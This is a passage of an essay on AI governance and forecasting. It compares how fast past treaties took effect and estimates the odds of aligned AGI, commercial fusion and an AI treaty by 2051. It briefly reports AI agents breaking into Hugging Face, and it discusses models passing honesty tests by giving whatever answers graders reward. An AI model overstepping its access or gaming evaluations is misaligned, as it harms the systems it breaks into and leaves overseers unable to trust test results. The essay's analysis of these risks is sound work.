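The inspections could also help governments spy on their citizens. *Is it Actually a Deal?* says that under the plan, at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips' worth of computing would come with a guarantee that AI companies don't keep users' data. The limit for computing without that guarantee is 100 billion chips' worth, a million times as much. The author who replied said that the plan would still work with far more private computing, and that every alternative except a shutdown would make surveillance even easier. But a government that had installed the taps might not want to give up what it could learn from them.

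Delay would also postpone the benefits of superintelligence. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok objects to large sacrifices of property rights without a much clearer account of the risks and solutions. He asks what anyone could have learned from a pause in 2023 that would have made Mythos safe. Larsen replied that the plan is to scale AI quickly to the level of top experts and pause only then.

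*AI 2040* projects that world output will grow about 200-fold in the 2030s, an average of 70% a year, even with superintelligence delayed. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by the middle of the decade, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Everyone receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that growth will reach even 50% in 2032. Inspections and capability ceilings don't depend on such growth, but political support for the plan might, because the dividend is supposed to compensate people who lose their jobs.

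### The authors' own doubts

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the six authors, says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for. In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy and asks others to write competing scenarios. The authors' greatest fear about the plan itself is that a harmful AI design will get through all the safeguards. One of them wishes they had thought more carefully about how AIs would become good at philosophy, since the AIs would help settle moral questions that people have been unable to answer.

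The group's newer forecasts make the timetable look even harder to meet. Its members now think that, without a slowdown, AI could well outperform top experts before 2028, at least a year before Plan A's deal begins. To prevent that, the current administration would have to negotiate the deal, possibly before the inspection devices are ready. Greenblatt thinks even a partial or badly implemented deal would help and could develop into a better one. The industry pause that the group now wants first could also give governments time to negotiate.

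## How long institutions take to change

The time an institution takes to change can be divided into three parts: from a public warning to an agreement, from the agreement to its becoming binding, and from then to a visible effect. A treaty that two presidents have signed, for example, still has to become binding and then be enforced. Measuring several cases this way makes them roughly comparable, although the choice of start and end dates is always debatable.

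### Nuclear weapons

The atomic bombings of August 1945 made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or control every dangerous step in producing nuclear energy, starting with the uranium mines. Its inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no country would be able to veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

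The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs before inspections began, and it refused to give up its veto. At the end of 1946 a UN commission approved the Baruch Plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. A country that leads in AI would likewise have reason to want inspections before it gave up its lead, and its rival would have reason to want them only afterward.

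Dwight Eisenhower made a much smaller proposal in December 1953. He wanted an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy peacefully and check that they did not divert nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established only three and a half years later, in July 1957. It offered most countries reactors and training, and it did not require any country to give up nuclear weapons it already had.

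The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took longer. Ireland raised the idea at the UN in 1958, countries signed the treaty in 1968, and it took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

For two decades the inspectors mostly checked the material that governments had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997, 51 years after the Baruch Plan, the agency approved stronger inspections designed to find hidden programmes. Its staff can now visit more places and take samples that reveal traces of undeclared work. Each country chooses whether to accept the stronger inspections, and Iran has never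 ratified them.

The treaty probably did a lot to limit the spread of nuclear weapons before then. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty was only part of the reason, because the United States also protected allies such as South Korea and put heavy pressure on them not to build a bomb.

### The ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are stable enough to reach the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

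The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but an international convention in 1985 set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the hole, and it took effect in January 1989. It initially required members only to halve their CFC use by the end of the 1990s. Members tightened the protocol in 1990 and again in 1992. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

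The agreement on CFCs came 13 years after the warning and became binding 15 months later. Rich countries phased the chemicals out seven years after that. The ozone layer is recovering more slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A UN-backed assessment in 2022 projected that it would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica.

This was very fast for a global treaty, for several reasons. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them. DuPont expected that it could sell substitutes, so it began supporting international limits in 1986. The Montreal Protocol also banned members from buying CFCs from countries outside it, so a country that refused to join would lose most of its customers. Developing countries got extra time to comply and, from 1990, financial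 help.

The protocol also lets members vote to speed up the phase-out of chemicals already on the list, without every parliament having to ratify a new treaty. A similar rule would be very useful in an AI agreement, since any limit on computing power or capability would soon be out of date.

AI has only some of these advantages. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) puts the United States' share of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75% and China's at about 15%. Two governments could therefore control most of it. Advanced chips also come from few factories, which would make trade measures effective. But the leading AI companies can't give up advanced AI the way DuPont gave up 2% of its revenue, and nobody has a substitute that would give its owner the same power as superintelligence.

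Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and countries did not agree to phase them down until 2016.

### Dated goals without penalties

According to UNRIC's *SDGs*, UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, with 169 targets, in 2015 for completion by 2030. The goals resemble the institutional part of a 25-year roadmap because they have dates and indicators but no penalty for missing them. Governments went from proposal to agreement within about three years, partly because the agreement was not binding.

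The results are poor. For the 139 targets with enough data to judge a trend, the United Nations' *Progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals* (2026) gives these shares:

| Progress by 2026 | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| On track | 15% |
| Moderate | 21% |
| Marginal | 32% |
| None | 17% |
| Worse than in 2015 | 15% |

UN officials usually quote the share of targets with at least moderate progress, which is 36%. Only about 21 targets are on track for 2030, and about the same number have gone backwards.

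Maternal mortality is an example of progress that is far too slow to meet its target. It fell from 228 deaths per 100,000 births in 2015 to 197 in 2023, or about 1.8% a year. Reaching the target of 70 by 2030 would require a fall of 14.8% a year. At the actual rate, it would reach 70 in about 2080.

The share of people using the internet rose from 40% to 74% in a decade, whereas none of the targets for gender equality is on track, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). Companies can make money by selling phones and data, but inheritance laws change only when legislators want to change them. The pandemic, wars and a record 23% fall in aid in 2025 also slowed progress, and nobody could have included these in a schedule in 2015.

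Even when countries meet a target, their success may be weak evidence that the goals helped. An earlier set of UN goals included halving the rate of extreme poverty by 2015, and the world did so about five years early. Most of the improvement came from economic growth in China, which would probably have happened without the goals.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member states added one during the negotiations. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years and three months after the proposal, which is quick for a law of this size covering 27 countries.

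The EU's AI Act applies in stages. Bans on practices such as social scoring took effect in February 2025, and duties for the developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Enforcement therefore began a year after the duties took effect, and five years and three months after the Act was proposed.

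The strictest rules in the EU's AI Act cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. It has postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. If there are no more delays, the whole Act will apply more than seven years after the Commission proposed it.

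The delay came largely from administrative work that nobody powerful was trying to block. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). One standard had appeared by October 2026. The Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models and instead pointed companies to a code of practice. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that postponed the rules, notes that many member states were also slow to set up their national authorities.

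That law itself passed quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Legislators also used it to ban apps that make fake nude images of real people. The ban has applied since 2 December, just over a year after the Commission proposed the law. So EU institutions can act within months when most participants want the same thing and a suitable bill is already under discussion.

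Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the delay only gives the EU more time, because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the changes to it are mostly cosmetic. The EU did not postpone the rules for the most capable models, and those rules matter most for a roadmap to aligned AGI. Someone who worries more about superintelligence could still complain that the EU spent years regulating AI that handles job applications.

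### The UN's panel and dialogue

In September 2024, UN members promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, and they created both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts first met in March 2026 and presented a preliminary report in July, when all 193 member states attended the first dialogue in Geneva.

The UN's AI panel has to report every year, while its climate counterpart takes six to seven years to complete a cycle of assessments, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments achieved this faster pace partly by leaving out difficult questions. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution that did not explain how the panel would set its own rules.

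The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also respond to events. In September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it published a brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. A well-founded warning within two months is useful, but it does not itself put any safeguard in place.

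Neither body can give orders. The panel's leaders decided not to recommend policies because they feared this would politicise its evidence. The dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027. After the first meeting, its organisers noted that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The UN will review the arrangement in September 2027.

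China is building a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement a year later. The IAEA took longer to reach that stage, but it is unclear what enforcement powers the new organisation will have.

### Autonomous weapons

Countries agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person making the decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years, they agreed to start drafting rules. They have until 2028 to finish and have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

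About 100 countries wanted binding rules on killer robots soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (The News International, *'Killer robots'*, 2026). The talks on these rules take place under a weapons convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy."

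The ozone negotiators had an agreement after 13 years, while the talks on autonomous weapons have taken equally long without producing one. This is a bad sign for AI treaties in general, because autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than superintelligence and their danger is easier to picture.

Supporters of a ban could leave the consensus process, as opponents of landmines did in 1996 after talks under the same weapons convention produced only weak limits. Canada invited willing countries to negotiate separately, and they signed a complete ban 14 months later. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and five European countries that felt threatened by Russia withdrew in 2025 and 2026. A treaty without the strongest countries can still save many lives if it concerns landmines, but it would do much less about superintelligence, which a single country could build.

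### The American superintelligence bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed to ban superintelligence permanently in the United States. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, according to the sponsors' summary. It would therefore prohibit most of what people call AGI, so an American company could not legally complete a roadmap to it.

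Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed the bill, and even if it fails, its text could be reused in a later one.

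### Are institutions too slow for AI?

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Warning or proposal | Agreement | Binding force | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1946 | 1968 | 1970 | 1997 (inspections that look for secret programmes) |
| Ozone | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | 1996 (rich countries' phase-out of CFCs) |
| EU AI Act | 2021 | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 to 2028 (enforcement in stages) |
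| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | None yet | None yet | None yet |

The EU looks fastest partly because its clock starts with a formal proposal, not with the first warning.

It is reasonable to conclude from these figures that institutions are too slow. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If governments now moved at the speed of the ozone negotiators, they would reach an agreement in 2036, make it binding at the end of 2037 and see the main effect in about 2044. At the speed of nuclear control, the agreement would come in 2045 and strong inspections in the 2070s. The Metaculus crowd expects a general AI system in 2030, before either agreement.

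But for most of those years, governments were unwilling to negotiate seriously. Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol itself began in December 1986 and took nine months. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1967, and countries signed it less than a year later. A shock that made governments willing to negotiate could therefore remove most of the wait.

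A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted it only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation two days later. That summer, experts at the IAEA drafted a convention requiring countries to notify others of any accident that might send radiation across a border. Governments adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect on 27 October, six months after the explosion. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had led only to voluntary guidelines.

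Chernobyl shows that a crisis can cut the time needed to reach an agreement from years to months, but the conditions were unusually good. The IAEA already existed, and its experts could start from the guidelines. The convention could take effect once three countries consented. Most importantly, it required governments only to report accidents, not to close reactors. A more demanding convention on the safety of the reactors themselves took until 1994, eight years after the explosion, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports.

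The response to AI shocks so far looks similar. In June 2026, about two months after Claude Mythos alarmed Washington, Donald Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tanner and colleagues report that participation is voluntary and that the order expressly rules out mandatory licences.

A worse incident could produce a binding agreement. It would help most with the negotiations, where the ozone and weapons talks lost the most time. It would help less with putting the agreement into effect, because someone would still have to write standards, train inspectors and build equipment. The EU's standards are late even though the law already exists. Drafting the text and building the inspection devices before any crisis would therefore be wise for the American–Chinese deal that *AI 2040* imagines for 2029. AI could speed up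 the drafting, but governments would still have to accept a loss of power.

### Founding a body and changing how power is used

Founding an organisation is easier than changing how states behave. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened within four years of Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing it, yet the nuclear powers kept building bombs. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took force in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The number has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow made agreements with each other and the Cold War ended.

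The agency's job was to stop other countries from diverting nuclear material, so this does not mean it failed. But a roadmap that listed "international nuclear agency by 1957" would have met that milestone on time while the danger the milestone was meant to reduce grew for almost 30 years. "A global AI institution by 2030" has the same weakness, because the UN panel would already satisfy some versions of it, yet the panel's report does not require any company to change its plans.

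A better milestone would be a powerful organisation having to act against its own wishes. DuPont and its competitors had to stop making a profitable product, even for customers who still wanted it. For AI, the equivalent might be a regulator making a company delay a model it wants to release, under a rule that also applies to its competitors. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would not count, because OpenAI made it alone and could have decided otherwise.

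The European Commission has had the power to restrict models for only four months, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power. It could pass this test within a year or two if it is willing to confront an American company. The test is harder between countries, because nobody can fine the United States or China the way the Commission can fine a company that breaks the rules. Each government would have to accept limits on its own military and companies, which is roughly what Baruch asked of the Soviet Union in 1946.

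## What the record implies for 2051

### A base rate for AGI

By the end of 2026, researchers will have tried and failed to build AGI for 70 years, counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. Someone who knew only that could use a rule devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is

m / (n + m + 1)

For AGI by the end of 2051, that gives 25/96, or about 26%.

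Laplace's rule assumes that the chance of success is unknown but the same every year, and starts by treating all values from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In 1956 it would therefore have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within one year and a 91% chance within ten, which was more optimistic than even Herbert Simon's forecasts. Because the rule's initial estimates were much too high, its current estimate is probably still too high, even after 70 years without AGI.

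Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, replaced the 50% chance of success in the first year with a lower one based on other hard problems. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the formula becomes m / (N + n + m − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached took a median of 75 years, though this list leaves out the fields that failed. A typical notable mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Davidson settled on roughly 1/300 for AGI and considered anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 reasonable. With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2051 is 25/394, or about 6%, and his range gives 2 to 13%.

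Davidson also tried counting research effort instead of years, since a year with twice as many researchers and far more computing power should count for more. Averaging several versions, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Some of his inputs are already out of date. In his cautious case, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but companies passed that figure more than ten years early. Assuming $100 billion instead raised one of his estimates for 2036 from 7% to 13%.

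### What current AI adds

These figures deliberately ignore what AI can do. Davidson imagines a forecaster who has been isolated since 1956 and told only how much effort went into AI each year and that AGI has not arrived. If that forecaster came out today, they would find AI finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more and speeding up AI research itself.

Bayes' rule says how far to move. Take the odds of AGI by 2051 and multiply them by how many times likelier this evidence is if AGI arrives by then than if it does not. Nobody can measure that multiplier, so it is worth trying two:

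| Starting estimate | Evidence 10 times likelier | Evidence 50 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace, 26% | 78% | 95% |
| Davidson's method, 6% | 40% | 77% |

Chess is a reason to be careful about choosing a large multiplier, because the first AI researchers would have chosen one for a machine that beat the world champion. But unlike a chess computer, today's systems do many kinds of work and help to build their successors, so a multiplier of fifty seems closer to the truth than ten. If governments don't ban AGI for decades, a reasonable estimate of the chance that it arrives by the end of 2051 is about 85%, which leaves room for an obstacle nobody has seen yet.

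### Why alignment stays uncertain

Laplace's rule is no help with alignment, because the answer depends on when the counting starts. If serious work began in 2000, the rule gives a 25/52, or 48%, chance of success by 2051. If it began in 2016, the chance rises to 25/36, or 69%, because there have been fewer years of failure. Davidson's 1/300 would give about 7% from either date, but nobody has a good reason to use that number for alignment.

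The larger problem is that current evidence of alignment is weak. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct regardless of the goals of the AI that produced it, but a good score on an honesty test could come from an honest model or from one that gives whatever answers its grader rewards. Suppose an aligned model would pass a set of tests 90% of the time and the other kind would pass 60% of the time. A pass would then multiply the odds of alignment by only 1.5, raising a 50% estimate to 60%. More tests with the same weakness would add little.

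Alignment may also be needed well before 2051. If AGI arrives in 2030, researchers have about four years rather than 25, unless people can keep the first systems under control while the work continues. A 60% chance that AGI, once built, will be aligned by 2051 is little better than a guess, and the record doesn't rule out 30% or 80%. Multiplying the 60% by the 85% chance that AGI is built by then gives about a 50% chance of aligned AGI by 2051.

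### Why projects run late

Fusion has a better reference class, because people have built thousands of large projects and recorded the results. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) used the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Planners focus on the project in front of them, see that each possible problem is unlikely, and assume that almost none will happen. But if a project faces 20 independent problems with a 5% chance each, at least one will occur 64% of the time. Adding some slack rarely fixes this, because people stay too close to their first estimate.

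Kahneman and Tversky recommended asking how long similar projects had taken. People often have this information but don't use it. Buehler (1994) describes the planning fallacy as being fairly pessimistic about plans in general while being optimistic about the task at hand.

Some optimism is deliberate. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, reports that when a consultant asked an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low, the engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Fusion start-ups also need investors, so their dates may be too early because of both deliberate and unintended optimism. Apollo shows that a very ambitious project can avoid underestimating its cost. Its engineers first estimated $10 billion and then $13 billion, NASA's leaders raised the estimate to $20 billion, and the programme came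 in on budget.

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, compare the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, after inflation:

| Project type | Average cost overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 12% | 7% |
| Aerospace | 60% | 42% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
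| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

They attribute the pattern to modularity. A solar farm repeats one small unit thousands of times, so builders learn quickly and a fault stays contained, while most reactors are close to one-offs. This is plausible, though solar farms are also simpler than reactors and the sample includes only 41. A separate Boston University study of 662 energy projects also found that wind and solar carried less construction risk and were less likely to be late.

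IT projects behave differently. Fewer than a fifth go more than 50% over budget, but the average overrun is 73%, so a few very large overruns must account for much of that average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that extreme delays are also more common than a bell curve would suggest, though less so than extreme cost overruns.

A first fusion plant most resembles a nuclear power station. The chips in a data centre are more like solar panels, since a company buys many identical ones. Developing an AI model somewhat resembles an IT project, but a company can abandon a bad training run and start another within months.

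The data from Flyvbjerg and his colleagues hardly apply to alignment or treaties. The researchers start measuring when someone approves a design, and nobody has a design for aligned AGI. The planning fallacy is also about people's own plans, so it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's target of March 2028 but not to push back every outside forecast of AI, since most of those have recently been too late.

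### A fusion plant on a nuclear schedule

*Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study for a Swiss energy foundation, reports delays for 200 nuclear projects, most of them power stations. Half took over 40% longer than planned, and a fifth took over 104% longer.

Suppose a company approves a commercial fusion plant and plans to open it seven years later. If its delays follow the same distribution, the chance that it opens by the end of 2051 depends on the date of approval:

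| Approved at the start of | Planned opening | Chance of opening by the end of 2051 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 2040 | Over 95% |
| 2036 | 2043 | About 85% |
| 2040 | 2047 | Just over 60% |
| 2044 | 2051 | About 15% |

Construction delays alone would therefore not prevent commercial fusion by 2051 if someone approved a sound design in the 2030s. But the nuclear figures come from completed projects, and fission already worked when they were built. A fusion company could approve a plant in 2033 and find in 2042 that the plant can't breed enough tritium, so these chances are best read as upper limits.

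### Combining the three goals

As an illustration, the chances by 2051 might be 0.5 for aligned AGI, 0.6 for at least one fusion plant selling electricity commercially, and 0.3 for a binding international agreement on advanced AI with working inspections. The first two roughly fit the evidence so far, while the third is a guess based on a few treaties. If the goals were independent, the chance of achieving all three would be 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%.

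The three goals are unlikely to be independent, because aligned AGI could help achieve the other two. Suppose fusion has an 80% chance with aligned AGI and 40% without it, and the agreement has a 50% chance with it and 10% without. Each goal's overall chance is the same as before (for fusion, half of 80% plus half of 40% is 60%). But the chance of achieving all three more than doubles, to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20%, because successes now tend to occur together, as do failures.

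Now suppose that misaligned AGI would end the whole programme, because people would lose control of events. If AGI has an 85% chance of arriving and aligned AGI 50%, misaligned AGI has 35%. The results for the three cases are:

| Assumption | All three | Fusion | Agreement | None of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals are independent | 9% | 60% | 30% | 14% |
| Aligned AGI helps the others | 20% | 60% | 30% | 27% |
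| It helps, and misaligned AGI ends the programme | 20% | 46% | 27% | 43% |

The last assumption doesn't change the chance of complete success, since a future with misaligned AGI already fell short of that. It mainly removes partial successes. Fusion might otherwise be some consolation if alignment fails, but under this assumption we would probably lose fusion too.

These estimates are sensitive to their inputs. If the chance that AGI is aligned were 30% instead of 60%, the 20% estimate would fall to about 10%.

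### Which goals depend on which

A roadmap to aligned AGI should leave fusion out, because AGI doesn't need it. *Challenges and opportunities for AI to help deliver fusion energy* (Agnello, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that AI may use 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030. If fusion started in 2035 and grew as fast as fission did, it would supply only about 140 terawatt-hours in 2051. AI companies will have to get nearly all their power elsewhere, even if Commonwealth or Helion succeeds. Removing fusion from the goals raises the illustrative chance of success from 9% to 15% if the goals are independent, and from 20% to 25% if aligned AGI helps.

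In the illustration, the chance of an agreement is 50% with aligned AGI and 10% without it. These numbers imply that the chance of aligned AGI is 83% with an agreement and 36% without one, but they don't show which causes which. Governments can wait for aligned AGI if it would make treaties easier, but waiting would be a serious mistake if an agreement would give researchers the time to align it.

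The second possibility seems more important. A company racing its rivals has less time to check a model, and the AI needed to help with diplomacy would arrive after the dangerous step. But alignment might be easy enough without a treaty, or a careful company might have a large enough lead.

An agreement could also delay AGI, and a 20-year ban could easily push it past 2051. Such a ban would make AGI less likely to arrive by the roadmap's date but more likely to be aligned when it did. Most people who think misaligned AGI could be catastrophic should prefer that trade.

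### How far AI could speed up fusion

AI is already useful in fusion research. Agnello and colleagues describe a model that predicts how a plasma evolves about a million times faster than conventional simulation, and methods that cut the search for promising alloys from years to weeks. AI can also adjust the magnets within milliseconds. Axios' *From years to weeks* (2026) reports that Commonwealth's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, expects a digital copy of its machine to compress "years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimization".

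However, a digital copy is reliable only where it can be checked against measurements. Google DeepMind (2026) notes that much of plasma physics is still poorly understood. Data on materials are even scarcer. Many candidate materials are only at level three or four on engineers' nine-level readiness scale, and designers can't yet say exactly how much damage each part must survive. Agnello and colleagues also warn that AI models often make confident predictions outside the range of their data.

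Suppose a first commercial plant needs five years of design, then four of construction, then six of testing. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. Even instant design would leave ten. To halve the total, AI would also have to cut construction time by a quarter and testing time by a third, for example by choosing better experiments or catching faulty parts earlier. In ITER's *Fusion future*, one speaker says AI could help with construction today.

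Agnello and colleagues think that AI, supercomputers and automated laboratories together could cut the time from concept to qualified material to a few years. That seems optimistic for parts that have to last for years, because a test at the rate of damage in a plant takes as long as the part's intended life. A stronger neutron source would help, but it has to be built first. AGI with cheap, capable robots could build many test facilities at once, which might save far more time than better simulations. A gain of five to ten years by 2051 is plausible, but fusion within a year or two of AGI is not plausible unless AGI finds a much simpler kind of reactor.

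### Milestones from 2027 to 2051

Missing a milestone can change a forecast more than hitting it. Suppose SPARC has a 90% chance of passing breakeven by 2030 if commercial fusion is coming by 2051, and a 60% chance if it isn't. Success would then raise the 60% estimate for commercial fusion to 69%, while failure would lower it to 27%. Failure would change the estimate more because breakeven is easier to achieve than commercial fusion.

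The table grades each milestone on five tests of credibility: a visible result, a definition set in advance, an independent judge, relevance to the final goal, and a probability or range of dates. 2035 and 2044 are proposed checkpoints that no one has promised to meet. The alignment milestones score worst, which is a large part of why the odds of achieving alignment are so uncertain.

| Date | Milestone | Tests passed | If it happens | If it doesn't |
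|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 3 (hard to see from outside, no independent judge) | Treat alignment as due before 2030 | Move AGI a few years later, unless a pause caused the delay |
| End of 2027 | Interpretability reliably detects most model problems | 1 (bears on the goal, but fails the rest) | Raise the odds of alignment if outsiders confirm it | Change little, since a miss is already likely |
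| March 2028 | OpenAI's automated AI researcher | 1 (bears on the goal, but fails the rest) | Ask how much of its work goes to safety | Find out whether research or safety caused the delay |
| 2028 | Draft rules on autonomous weapons | 3 (may not be binding, no probability) | Raise the odds of an AI treaty if the rules bind the major powers | Lower them slightly |
| 2029 | American–Chinese deal with inspections | 4 (no probability) | Raise the odds of alignment, and expect AGI later | Rely more on company safeguards |
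| April 2030 | General AI by Metaculus's definition | 5 | Raise the odds of AGI, but not of alignment | Change little, since the crowd gave it even odds |
| 2030 | SPARC passes breakeven | 3 (no independent judge or probability) | Raise the odds of fusion a little | Lower them a lot |
| Early 2030s | ARC supplies 400 MW | 4 (no required running time) | Expect other companies to approve plants | Wait for the cause, since a few years' delay is normal |
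| 2035 | AI finishes multiweek software projects alone and automates over half of AI research | 3 (no independent judge or probability) | Expect AGI soon if it hasn't arrived | Cut the odds of AGI by 2051 to perhaps 50% |
| 2039 | ITER burns deuterium and tritium | 3 (matters less if private machines work, no probability) | Use its data to improve plant designs | Change little if a private plant is running |
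| Start of 2044 | A company has approved a commercial fusion plant | 5 | Estimate the opening date from nuclear delays | Cut the odds of commercial fusion by 2051 to 15% or less |
| End of 2051 | Aligned AGI | 2 (visible only in part, no agreed test or judge) | Keep checking, since a later system could still fail | If AGI is only late, continue; if it is misaligned, more time may not help |
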